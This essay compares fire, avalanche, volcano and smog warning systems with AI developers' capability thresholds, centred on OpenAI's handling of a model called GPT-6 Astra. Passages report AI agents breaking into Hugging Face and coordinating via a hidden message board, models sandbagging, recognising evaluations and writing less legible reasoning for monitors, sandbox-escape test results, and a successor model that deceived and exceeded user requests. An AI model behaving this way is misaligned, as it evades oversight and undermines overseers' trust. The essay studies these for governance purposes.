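Grootemaat and colleagues used expert opinion because few fires had direct measurements of their speed or heat. To check how consistent the experts were, they asked them all to rate the same two written scenarios, and about 20 replied to each. Nearly everyone put the first, a small grassfire that one crew put out easily, in Category 2. The second was a 123-hectare forest fire, described with less background information. Ratings for it ranged from Category 2 to Category 4 on the new scale, and from Low-Moderate to Extreme on McArthur's. The experts therefore agreed less about the more complex fire, which is the kind where a reliable standard matters most.

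The participants also knew the forecast when they rated a fire, because the trial asked them to compare the two. Some may have given ratings closer to the forecast because they had seen it. Not all of the participants were independent of the project, either. The published list of participants names four people from New South Wales, which supplied 142 of the 264 live observations, and all four co-wrote the paper. Others may have contributed, since the list has only 41 names. A trial with independent raters who hadn't seen the forecast would have been more convincing.

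Firefighting also distorts the comparison. On a day with a high rating, crews on standby may put out a fire in minutes. An expert then sees a small fire and gives it a low rating, although it could have become a large one. Some of the system's ratings that look too high may therefore have been correct and helped to prevent large fires.

Avalanche services often check a regional forecast against the danger levels that trained observers estimate on the slopes. These estimates use the same scale as the forecast, but they are subjective and describe one place at one time (Techel and Schweizer, 2017). Techel, Dürr and Schweizer (2016) compared 1,120 pairs of estimates by different observers in the same forecast region, an area of about 225 square kilometres. The observers in each pair agreed 79% of the time.

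The 79% agreement between observers limits how well any forecast can score. If observers make independent mistakes, each is right about 89% of the time, since 0.89 × 0.89 is 0.79. A perfect forecast would then match a single observer only 89% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflected real differences in snow conditions within a region, but some observers also consistently rate the danger higher or lower than others.

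Agreement between observers and the forecast can also be misleadingly high if observers copy the forecast. The magazine PowderGuide reports that the avalanche service in Tyrol found its observers lowered their estimates only after the official bulletin did.

### Ratings compared with houses and lives lost

Fire danger ratings can be tested against counts of destroyed houses and deaths. Blanchi, Lucas and colleagues (2010), in *Meteorological conditions and wildfire-related houseloss in Australia*, compared the FFDI with losses from 54 fires that destroyed 8,256 houses between 1957 and 2009. Most of the losses happened on days when the index exceeded 100, and few when it stayed below 50. Blanchi, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *Bushfire fatalities and house loss in Australia*, extended the record back to 1901 and included 825 deaths. Over 60% of the deaths and 75% of the house losses happened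 on days when the index was above 100 at 3 p.m.

Three disasters dominate the house losses above 100: the Hobart fires of 1967, Ash Wednesday in 1983 and Black Saturday in 2009. The thousands of houses therefore provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separate cases would, even though the figures resemble a good hit rate.

The figures also leave out false alarms. In the 2010 study, virtually all the losses occurred on days in the top 0.5% of the index for their region. Each region has nearly two such days a year, or about 97 over the study's 53 years. The whole country had only 54 destructive fires in that time, so most of those days must have passed without the loss of a house. The index could identify dangerous conditions, but not which of those days would bring losses.

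*Developing an impact index for the Australian Fire Danger Rating System* (Krix, Monks and colleagues, 2025) models that part separately. It compares 10,865 buildings that fires destroyed with 11,971 that survived within 250 metres of them. The model uses the number of buildings nearby, the share of cleared land, tree height and the ruggedness of the ground. It leaves out the weather, which the Fire Behaviour Index already covers. The model correctly identified 67% of the destroyed buildings but wrongly marked 31% of the survivors as losses. These are still useful results for neighbouring buildings, many of which faced the same fire.

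### Volcanic alerts before eruptions

Volcano observatories announce a volcano's condition on a scale of a few alert levels, which authorities often use when deciding on evacuations. In *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) examined the alerts around 194 eruptions of 60 volcanoes in 11 countries from 1990 to 2013. They tracked the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended.

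| What the alert level did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not change | 75 | 39% |
| Rose only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Rose, then fell before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Rose before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues count the last two rows as appropriate, which gives a success rate of 19%, a figure they call "disconcertingly low". The rate is about 30% for larger eruptions, which tend to give longer and stronger warning signs. Some of the smaller eruptions were puffs of ash or steam explosions that gave almost no detectable warning.

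Better instruments seem to help observatories raise alerts before eruptions. They raised the alert appropriately before 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers close by, and before 43% at volcanoes with three or four, along with other equipment. But the researchers had to classify each volcano by its latest known equipment, which may not have been in place when it erupted.

About a third of all alerts, roughly 58, were not followed by an eruption within 30 days. Winson and colleagues consider these alerts appropriate because the volcanoes were restless, and counting them as successes raises the share of appropriate alerts to 55%. A stricter reader could count them as false alarms. Observatories raised about 100 alerts before any eruption began, and in roughly 60 cases they lowered the level again before one occurred, giving a false alarm ratio of around 60%.

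Which figure is fair depends on whether the alert level was meant to describe the volcano's current state or predict an eruption. An alert that no eruption follows can still be correct as a description, but not as a prediction. Even for judging descriptions, the data are incomplete, because nobody counted the times when a volcano was restless and the observatory issued no alert.

At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, the observatory did not raise the alert to its highest level even when ash columns reached 7 to 10 kilometres, because few people on the ground were in danger. The alert level was too low for the volcano's activity, but it may have been right for the risk to people.

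### What could take the place of the fires for AI

A capability threshold describes what a model can do now, much as a report of volcanic unrest describes a volcano's current state. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity could therefore be correct even if no catastrophe follows. But someone still has to check the rating against evidence other than the tests that produced it.

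*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes the reliability of a rating from its validity. A rating is reliable if different evaluators would reach it, and valid if it reflects the real danger. The avalanche study tested reliability, and AI companies could easily do the same by giving the same evidence to several separate panels. Comparing ratings with house losses tests validity, which is much harder to do for AI. Kasirzadeh raised six challenges about the first version of Anthropic's policy, including accountability for false negatives, where a model is assigned too low a level and so gets weaker safeguards than it needs.

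AI incident records are the closest counterpart to the past fires that the fire researchers used. OpenAI reported a similar check in September. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the company checked its production safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would probably have prevented it. But this was only one incident, and OpenAI both caused it and judged the result.

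A larger collection of incidents would also have gaps. Criminals don't announce that they used a model, and victims may not know. Successful safeguards would also hide the danger, just as a fire crew that arrives early hides how far the fire could have spread. If Astra's filters stopped every attack, its incident record would look the same as that of a model that couldn't attack anything.

A controlled uplift trial avoids some of these gaps. Researchers randomly give some people but not others access to a model, then compare how well the two groups perform a task that is harmless in itself. The research group Active Site ran a large trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that resembled stages of work with viruses.

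Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the whole sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Taking the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help.

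Few people succeeded in the trial, so it had the same difficulty with rare events as Finley's tornado forecasts. If 5% of people succeed unaided, researchers would need nearly 900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles the rate. Trials are also slow. This one tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time it was published. It is good evidence that models with high scores on biology questions did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but weak evidence about what Astra could do for novices now.

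### Benchmarks and experts in the Astra decision

OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity using evidence from benchmarks, its own experts and an outside security company, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It did not run an uplift trial, and the definition of Critical doesn't require one, because the definition concerns what a model can do without human help.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was the weakest part of that evidence. The test uses 41 known security flaws and gives partial credit for intermediate steps towards a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. But on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different published flaw that it remembered, so the score measured memory as well as skill. A perfect score also can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what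 the test requires.

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the fresh test is better evidence, because OpenAI limited that test to flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The next table gives results from four other tests. The security company Irregular ran the last two.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how privately written programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
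| Sandbox Bench | Get past the restrictions of software like that used inside OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and use flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long offensive tasks at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Together, these results make it very unlikely that Astra's advantage over Sol came from memorised answers. They do not establish that Astra is Critical, because the definition refers to "hardened" targets and most of the tests used easier ones.

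OpenAI's expert assessment addressed that requirement. The experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, then supervised it for safety without giving it hints or direction. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If they hadn't checked, the company would have counted a success against a weaker target than it intended. Astra also defeated a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

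Irregular's outside testing complicates this result. Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two findings may be compatible, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 assistant agents with web access, while Irregular tested it without the public internet, and they may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures, because one verified success shows that a model has an ability, while a failure may only be due to the wrong test conditions. But no outsider has yet reproduced the part of the evidence on which the Critical rating most depends.

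Reproducing the results would still not show how much harm to expect. To cause harm, someone would have to get past Astra's safeguards, choose a target with the flaw and act before the software's owner repaired it. The same ability can also reduce harm, since OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. In the Australian system, Krix and colleagues could build a separate model of harm because they had data on more than 10,000 destroyed buildings. Nobody has a similar record of attempts to break into organisations with a model's help, including those that failed.

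A biology benchmark can measure something far from the outcome of interest. Astra scored 48% on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, or 63% excluding questions it refused to answer. The 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs was 36%, so Astra answered these written questions better than most of the experts. The test did not measure whether a novice could carry out the procedures with Astra's help, and the 2025 trial is a reason not to assume that one could.

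### Tests that a model can fail on purpose

Unlike a weather instrument, an AI model might score low on purpose to avoid restrictions, which evaluators call sandbagging. Astra could score low on purpose without being detected when told to, but OpenAI did not report that the model had done so to avoid a higher rating.

OpenAI explains that sandbagging is hard to identify from a model's actions because a deliberate mistake looks like an accidental one. Evaluators therefore also read the model's written reasoning, but Astra's is often shorter and less revealing than Sol's. Astra can also do more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. By contrast, fire researchers can trust their measurement of a fire's speed without knowing why it spread slowly.

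Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 51% at the maximum, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

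Underperformance can cause misses but not false alarms, because a model can't fake a working attack that experts have checked. It therefore doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity, but it could make findings that Astra falls below a threshold wrong. For biology, OpenAI introduced three new tests of the abilities relevant to the Critical level and kept a fourth, and Astra fell short of the provisional pass mark on all four. OpenAI partly addressed refusals, one cause of low scores, by also running the three new tests on a version trained to help with everything. That version did somewhat better on two and worse on the third, but still fell short on all three.

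On an older biology test, which OpenAI has since retired, Astra scored 0% and the weaker Sol scored 7.6%. A zero from the stronger model could mean that it lacked the ability, that the test was faulty or that it held back. OpenAI had found that a variable name in the test let some earlier versions of the model infer how many correct answers each question had. But that fault would have made the test easier, so it doesn't explain the zero.

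## What each level obliges people to do

A correct rating reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Some ratings are mostly advice, such as those in avalanche bulletins, and a skier can usually set out whatever the danger level. In other systems, an official weighs the level with other facts before issuing a binding order, as Australian fire chiefs do when they declare fire bans. Elsewhere, a rule sets in advance which measures apply at each level. Delhi's measures for smog range from parking charges to a ban on lorries. AI developers commit in advance to act when a model reaches a level, but mostly do not specify what they will do.

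### Fire bans, schools and harvests

All Australian states use the same four fire danger ratings, but a rating alone triggers only some of the restrictions people associate with it.

| Measure | State | Who decides | Link to the public rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fire ban | Victoria | Country Fire Authority | Separate declaration |
| Total fire ban | New South Wales | Rural Fire Service commissioner | Separate declaration |
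| School closure | Victoria, New South Wales | Education department | Follows a Catastrophic rating, for schools at high risk |
| Harvest and vehicle movement ban | Western Australia | Local government | Separate declaration |
| Stopping the grain harvest | South Australia | Farmers, under a code of practice | Follows conditions in the paddock |

A total fire ban normally covers one or more fire weather districts for a whole day. Nobody may light a fire in the open, though people can still use gas and electric barbecues under certain conditions. Breaking a ban in Victoria can lead to two years in prison. Bans usually accompany Extreme and Catastrophic ratings, but the law in Victoria and New South Wales doesn't tie them to any rating. Officials can therefore consider factors that the Fire Behaviour Index leaves out. Western Australia's fire service, for example, can declare a ban because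 widespread fires have already stretched its crews.

School closures leave much less to judgement. When Victoria's authorities rate a district Catastrophic, the schools there that the education department lists as at high bushfire risk close for the day. The department confirms the closure the day before and doesn't reverse it if the forecast improves, so that parents can plan. Some schools will therefore close on days that turn out mild. In New South Wales, about 600 schools closed on 12 November 2019, the first day with a Catastrophic forecast for Greater Sydney.

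The harvest rules show that an activity can have its own trigger for stopping work. Combine harvesters can start fires in dry grain, and a district rating is a poor guide to the wind in one paddock. Under South Australia's code, farmers stop harvesting when McArthur's grassland index, calculated from local conditions, passes 35. They can start again when the wind drops in the evening, whereas a ban based on the district's daily rating would stop them for the whole day.

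Some duties don't depend on the day's rating. In New South Wales, anyone who wants to burn off vegetation during the bushfire danger period, usually October to March, needs a permit even on a cool, damp day.

### Whether fire bans prevent fires

Comparing days with and without a fire ban can't show whether bans work, because officials declare them in the worst weather. Suppose a region has six accidental fires on an ordinary summer day and ten on a day with a ban. If the heat and wind would have led to 15 fires without the ban, it prevented a third of them, even though the day had more fires than usual. The estimate of the ban's effect depends entirely on the figure of 15, which nobody can observe.

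A fairer test would compare neighbouring districts with nearly the same weather, only one of which had a ban. Even then, officials may have declared the ban because they knew of some extra danger there. There is little direct evidence that bans reduce ignitions. The economist Jeffrey Prestemon and colleagues found in 2010 that prevention education in Florida had reduced accidental fires from causes such as campfires and burning rubbish. This suggests that people can be persuaded to start fewer fires, but it doesn't show whether a legal ban would have the same effect.

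The Black Saturday fires of 2009 show the limits of a ban more clearly. All of Victoria was under a total fire ban on the day. The royal commission into the fires found that failed electricity equipment had caused five of the 11 major fires that began that day, including the Kilmore East fire, which killed 119 people. A ban on campfires and welding doesn't prevent fires started by broken power lines or lightning, and arson is already illegal.

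### Delhi's preset measures

Delhi's Graded Response Action Plan requires much more than a fire ban. India's environment ministry brought it into force in January 2017, after the Supreme Court of India had pressed for such a plan. The Commission for Air Quality Management, a statutory body for Delhi and the surrounding region, now runs it. India's air quality index goes up to 500 and, like the American one, is based on the worst pollutant. The table shows the stages as they stood in November 2024, with examples of the measures. Each stage adds its measures to those of the stages below it.

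| Stage | Index | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| I, Poor | 201–300 | Builders must control dust, and police and inspectors enforce rules on burning waste and vehicle exhaust |
| II, Very Poor | 301–400 | Limits on diesel generators, higher parking charges, more buses and metro trains |
| III, Severe | 401–450 | Non-essential construction, stone crushing and mining stop, and older petrol and diesel cars must stay off the road in Delhi and nearby districts |
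| IV, Severe+ | Above 450 | Most lorries may not enter Delhi unless they carry essential goods or use cleaner engines, and work stops on public projects such as highways and flyovers |

Stage IV also lets governments close schools, send office staff home and restrict cars by number plate.

A fixed list saves officials from negotiating with builders, hauliers and schools while the air gets worse. It also lets a construction company know in October what restrictions it would face if the index reached 420 in November. But each stage starts only when a sub-committee of the Commission issues an order, and in November 2024 it issued two of these orders late.

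Since 2022 the Commission had been supposed to act on forecasts, up to three days before the air reached a stage's threshold. Delhi's daily index was 418 on 13 November 2024, within the range for Stage III, but the Commission delayed imposing that stage because forecasters expected the air to improve. The index was 424 the next day, and Stage III took effect on the morning of the 15th. By the evening of 17 November the index had passed 450, and Stage IV took effect the next morning. The index for 18 November was 494, close to the top of the scale.

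The Supreme Court heard the case that day. Justices Abhay Oka and Augustine George Masih criticised the Commission for waiting, ordered the region's governments to enforce Stage IV, and forbade them to relax it without the Court's permission, even if the index fell below 450. On 5 December the Court allowed a return to Stage II, but told the Commission to impose Stage III if the index passed 350 and Stage IV if it passed 400.

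The designers added forecasts so that the Commission could act early, but a hopeful forecast also gave it a reason to delay. A safer rule would let the Commission start a stage early because of a forecast, but never delay one after the measured index has crossed the threshold. The Court's instruction amounted to this rule, with lower thresholds as an extra margin.

The lower thresholds did not last. In November 2025 the Commission delayed Stage III while the index was above 360, and imposed it on 11 November, when the index reached 425. Later that month it instead moved many measures one stage earlier, such as having half of office staff work from home, which moved from Stage IV to Stage III. Like the lower thresholds, this change brings action forward, but it leaves the meaning of each stage's name unchanged.

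### Compliance and effect in Delhi

An order to stop lorries works only if it is enforced. On 22 November 2024 the Supreme Court doubted that anyone was checking vehicles at about 100 of Delhi's 113 road entry points. It told the police to staff all of them and sent 13 lawyers to inspect. Over the following weeks it found serious failures of enforcement. The Court had also ordered the region's governments to pay construction workers for the days they lost, and on 2 December it found that none had fully complied. Workers who lose their wages have a strong reason to work on a closed site, so failing to pay them also weakens the construction ban.

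The plan's effect on air quality is hard to measure for the same reason that fire bans are hard to evaluate. Stage IV begins when the air is unusually bad, often because there is little wind, and pollution falls when the wind returns whether or not the lorries have stopped.

There is better evidence for one component, letting cars with odd and even number plates drive on alternate days. Delhi tried this twice in 2016, before the plan existed. The economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the city's air with that of nearby places and found that fine particles fell by about 15% during the scheme's hours in January but did not fall in April. The weather probably explains the difference, since winter air traps exhaust close to the ground. Even the January reduction would still leave an index of 494 at a dangerous level.

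India's lockdown in the spring of 2020 gives a rough upper limit on what such measures can achieve. Susanta Mahato and colleagues found that particle pollution in Delhi fell by about half when nearly all traffic, construction and industry stopped. Stage IV stops much less, and it can't stop farmers in neighbouring states from burning crop stubble, which on some November days supplies over a third of Delhi's fine particles.

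### What AI developers promise at each level

AI developers attach safeguards to their levels, OpenAI most explicitly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also control those risks during development, even if it never intends to release the model. The extra duty makes sense because a model that can break into hardened systems could cause harm during testing or if someone stole it.

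The next table compares these duties with those in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and in the policy Anthropic has used since February 2026.

| Developer and level | Before release | During development or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | The duty to control development risks starts at Critical |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same standard, for a more dangerous ability | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
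| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | A safety case that a company governance body accepts | Recommended security levels, and a safety case before large-scale internal use for the research levels |
| Anthropic, capability thresholds | Existing ASL-3 protections stay, with further plans for each threshold | Plans for each threshold, with no fixed tier of protections |

Google DeepMind's approach obliges the company to make a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A governance body has to accept or reject it. The company also recommends stronger security for the files of models that could automate AI research than for those of models that could help with weapons.

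Anthropic's system most resembled Delhi's fixed list before the company dropped most of its safety levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which included filters to block help with weapons and more than 100 security controls. It applied these protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had.

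Fixed lists work less well for AI than for vehicles, because attackers adapt to them. People who want a model's help with a cyberattack will look for wording that gets past its filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore have a reason to promise a result and choose the method later. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept such a promise, because "sufficiently minimized" is a judgement, whereas an inspector can see whether a building site is working during Stage III.

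*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the standard for High does little to distinguish its requirements from those of any other level, because sufficiently minimising the risk would be necessary and enough at any level of danger. The wording does rule out releasing a dangerous model with no safeguards, but it leaves most of the harder cases to the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes what the company's internal advisers can recommend, from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections.

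### The promises of twelve companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI measured how much the companies had committed to. In December 2025 they scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a reason and a quotation from the framework for each of the 780 scores.

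Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The table gives the medians for four parts of risk management, and the score a company would get if it copied, for each criterion, the best practice found in any framework.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
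| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that AI is not too new for firm commitments. A company could have tripled the median score by adopting only what at least one competitor had already promised. The gap between the median and that higher score is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy audit committees from banks, but there is no mature method of analysing AI risk for them to copy.

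The study's standard for triggers is a pair of measurements, one for danger and one for safeguards. For instance, a company might promise that if a model completes half the tasks in a cyberattack test, the company's filters must block 99% of attempts to misuse it. If the filters can't reach 99%, development or release stops until they can. An outsider could check both numbers. Stelling and colleagues found that companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

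The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that supplied the standard. A different standard would have given different percentages, though the policies would still contain the vague phrases. The scores also don't show how a company behaves, because it may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since rewritten.

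### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to trigger the duty to control risks during development, so OpenAI's handling of it is a test of how the company acts under that duty.

| Date | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical for cybersecurity | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with the largest planned run still on hold |
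| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Announced limits on its advanced cyber functions |
| 3 September | Safeguards were sufficient | Released Astra |

OpenAI announced its first finding within a day of reaching it. The stricter controls included isolated test environments, limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's files. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

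On 18 August a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. OpenAI had also set a time limit for responding to alerts from its new monitoring system. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The framework mostly lacks preset measures like this one, which specifies a signal, a time limit and an action. It also calls for a pause when the teams are in doubt, whereas doubt about the forecast in Delhi had led to a delay.

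OpenAI said Astra could cause severe harm if criminals used it or if it took unauthorised actions without any malicious user. To guard against criminal use, the company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. To guard against unauthorised actions, it added monitors that can stop a task while Astra is working. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for software that connects directly to the model, the task ends.

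OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions to a few testers, and planned to widen it through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that these limits also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and repairing flaws in their own systems. Unlike a fire ban, a restriction on a cyber model removes a means of defence as well as a means of attack, so the strictest restriction is not always the safest.

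By the time it released Astra, OpenAI also required a model like it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, Sol. But Astra's written reasoning revealed less than Sol's, so monitoring had become less dependable just as the company extended it to more of the model's work. OpenAI judged the combination of safeguards sufficient, but an outsider can't tell how much weight it gave to the less dependable monitoring.

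### Whether the trigger worked as written

The duty applies when a model "reaches" Critical, but OpenAI acted 25 days before it found that the model had done so. Treating a model that may have crossed the threshold as if it had is sensible when the tests take weeks and the model could cause harm in the meantime. Delhi's officials waited even though they had a clearer signal, a measured index above the threshold.

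Whether OpenAI did enough is harder to determine. The threshold table in version 2 of the framework requires the company to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. If those controls counted as the Critical standard, the company followed the rule. But if the standard did not exist until OpenAI described its required safeguards on 1 September, then on a strict reading all of Astra's development should have stopped on the day OpenAI made the finding. The first reading is more plausible because OpenAI was already sorting its work by whether it met the stricter controls, but the framework doesn't make clear when a standard counts as specified.

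The most expensive step, a two-week training pause, was also not triggered by the framework's levels. OpenAI attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents involved had worked together for months, leaving notes for each other on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at that time, which is the level at which the duty to control development risks begins, so that duty did not apply to the models behind the worst incident of the summer. This is a stronger criticism of the threshold than any delay over Astra, because even full compliance would not have required the missing safeguards.

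The test for release was as loose as the critics had predicted. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra to attack hardened systems, but it set no percentage to compare with Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%. That rate also leaves out OpenAI's other filters. If those filters caught 90% of the attempts Astra didn't refuse, fewer than one attempt in 100 would succeed. If they caught only attempts that Astra would have refused anyway, 8.5% would still succeed. Outsiders could have judged the decision if OpenAI had set a pass mark for the whole system.

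Anthropic faced similar dangers but did not slow down. A few days before OpenAI reported its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models. But each AI company follows only its own trigger, whereas all builders in Delhi have to stop at the same index value.

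### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld without a threshold

On 28 September OpenAI went further than it had with Astra and cancelled the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back for directions.

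Going by the reasons OpenAI gave, no capability threshold required this decision, because none of the framework's thresholds covers a tendency to deceive. A threshold may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI wants a very high standard of alignment from any model with Critical cyber abilities, because such a model could do great damage by acting without permission. If GPT-6.1 matched its predecessor's skills, its failures of honesty could have meant that its safeguards were insufficient. But Jain reportedly cited the model's behaviour and did not mention a level.

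The two cases suggest that a model's abilities are an incomplete basis for a trigger. OpenAI released Astra, which was at Critical, but kept GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company because of how it behaved. OpenAI's levels are like a rating of how fiercely a fire would burn, while alignment tests are closer to an estimate of how likely one is to start. The Australian rating also leaves out ignition, but fire chiefs can consider it when they decide on a ban. OpenAI used the same kind of discretion with GPT-6.1 Astra and was more cautious than its written levels required.

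Discretion is also hard to rely on. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within its scope. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. The comparison supports withholding the model, but carmakers must also meet braking standards written by others, while only OpenAI could see the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

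On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a duty that would apply regardless of capability level. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The proposal resembles the Australian burning permit, which people need throughout the danger period whatever the day's rating. It would also have covered the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, if the models involved counted as frontier models. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing the company's safeguards by stage of work: contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before and during internal use, and protection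 against misuse once customers have access.

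## Who sets the level, and the cost of being wrong

OpenAI relied on its own staff's judgement when it released GPT-6 Astra and withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Public hazard systems divide the authority to make such judgements in several ways, and volcanologists have argued at length about how it should be divided. Officials may leave people beside an erupting volcano if they wait too long to evacuate a town, but evacuating too readily wastes money and may lose people's trust.

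### Scientists who rate and officials who evacuate

In the United States, scientists at volcano observatories set alert levels, which run from Normal through Advisory and Watch to Warning. The levels describe only what a volcano is doing, and civil authorities decide whether to close roads or evacuate.

The volcanologist Papale defends this separation in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*. Geologists can interpret earthquakes and gas readings, but they have no special knowledge of what it costs to evacuate a city and no public mandate to decide whether to do it. If they let those costs influence their assessment of the volcano, the costs will be counted twice when officials weigh them too.

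Papale thinks alert levels themselves undermine the separation. Volcanic unrest has no natural steps, so a level is useful only for the actions people attach to it. A scientist who moves a volcano from Watch to Warning is in effect choosing those actions. For volcanoes near cities, Papale would have scientists publish probabilities instead, such as a 10% chance of an eruption this month, and let officials decide what to do. Papale accepts alert levels where speed matters most, as in warnings to aircraft, or where precautions are cheap.

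Research inside the US observatories found that scientists already considered consequences. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) describes 93 interviews, held between 2007 and 2009, with scientists and users of their warnings. *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011) reports that observatories were supposed to set levels by the volcano's activity alone, according to official documents, but that nearly every interviewee from the national volcano programme discussed the role of risk. *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (Fearnley, 2013) calls the decision "a complex negotiation of perceived social and environmental risks".

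Some of the scientists worried about making a "bad call", especially lowering a level just before an eruption. A senior scientist in Alaska admitted that the observatory probably kept levels raised too long. Some colleagues would raise a level at the first unusual reading, while others would wait until they were nearly certain. At the Cascades observatory, staff went on alert themselves before they raised the public level, and relaxed before they lowered it.

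Fearnley also sat in on a 2008 meeting about whether to lower Mount St. Helens from Advisory to Normal. Many of the scientists thought the volcano was no longer active, but some data suggested otherwise. The scientist in charge kept the level at Advisory and planned to review it a month later.

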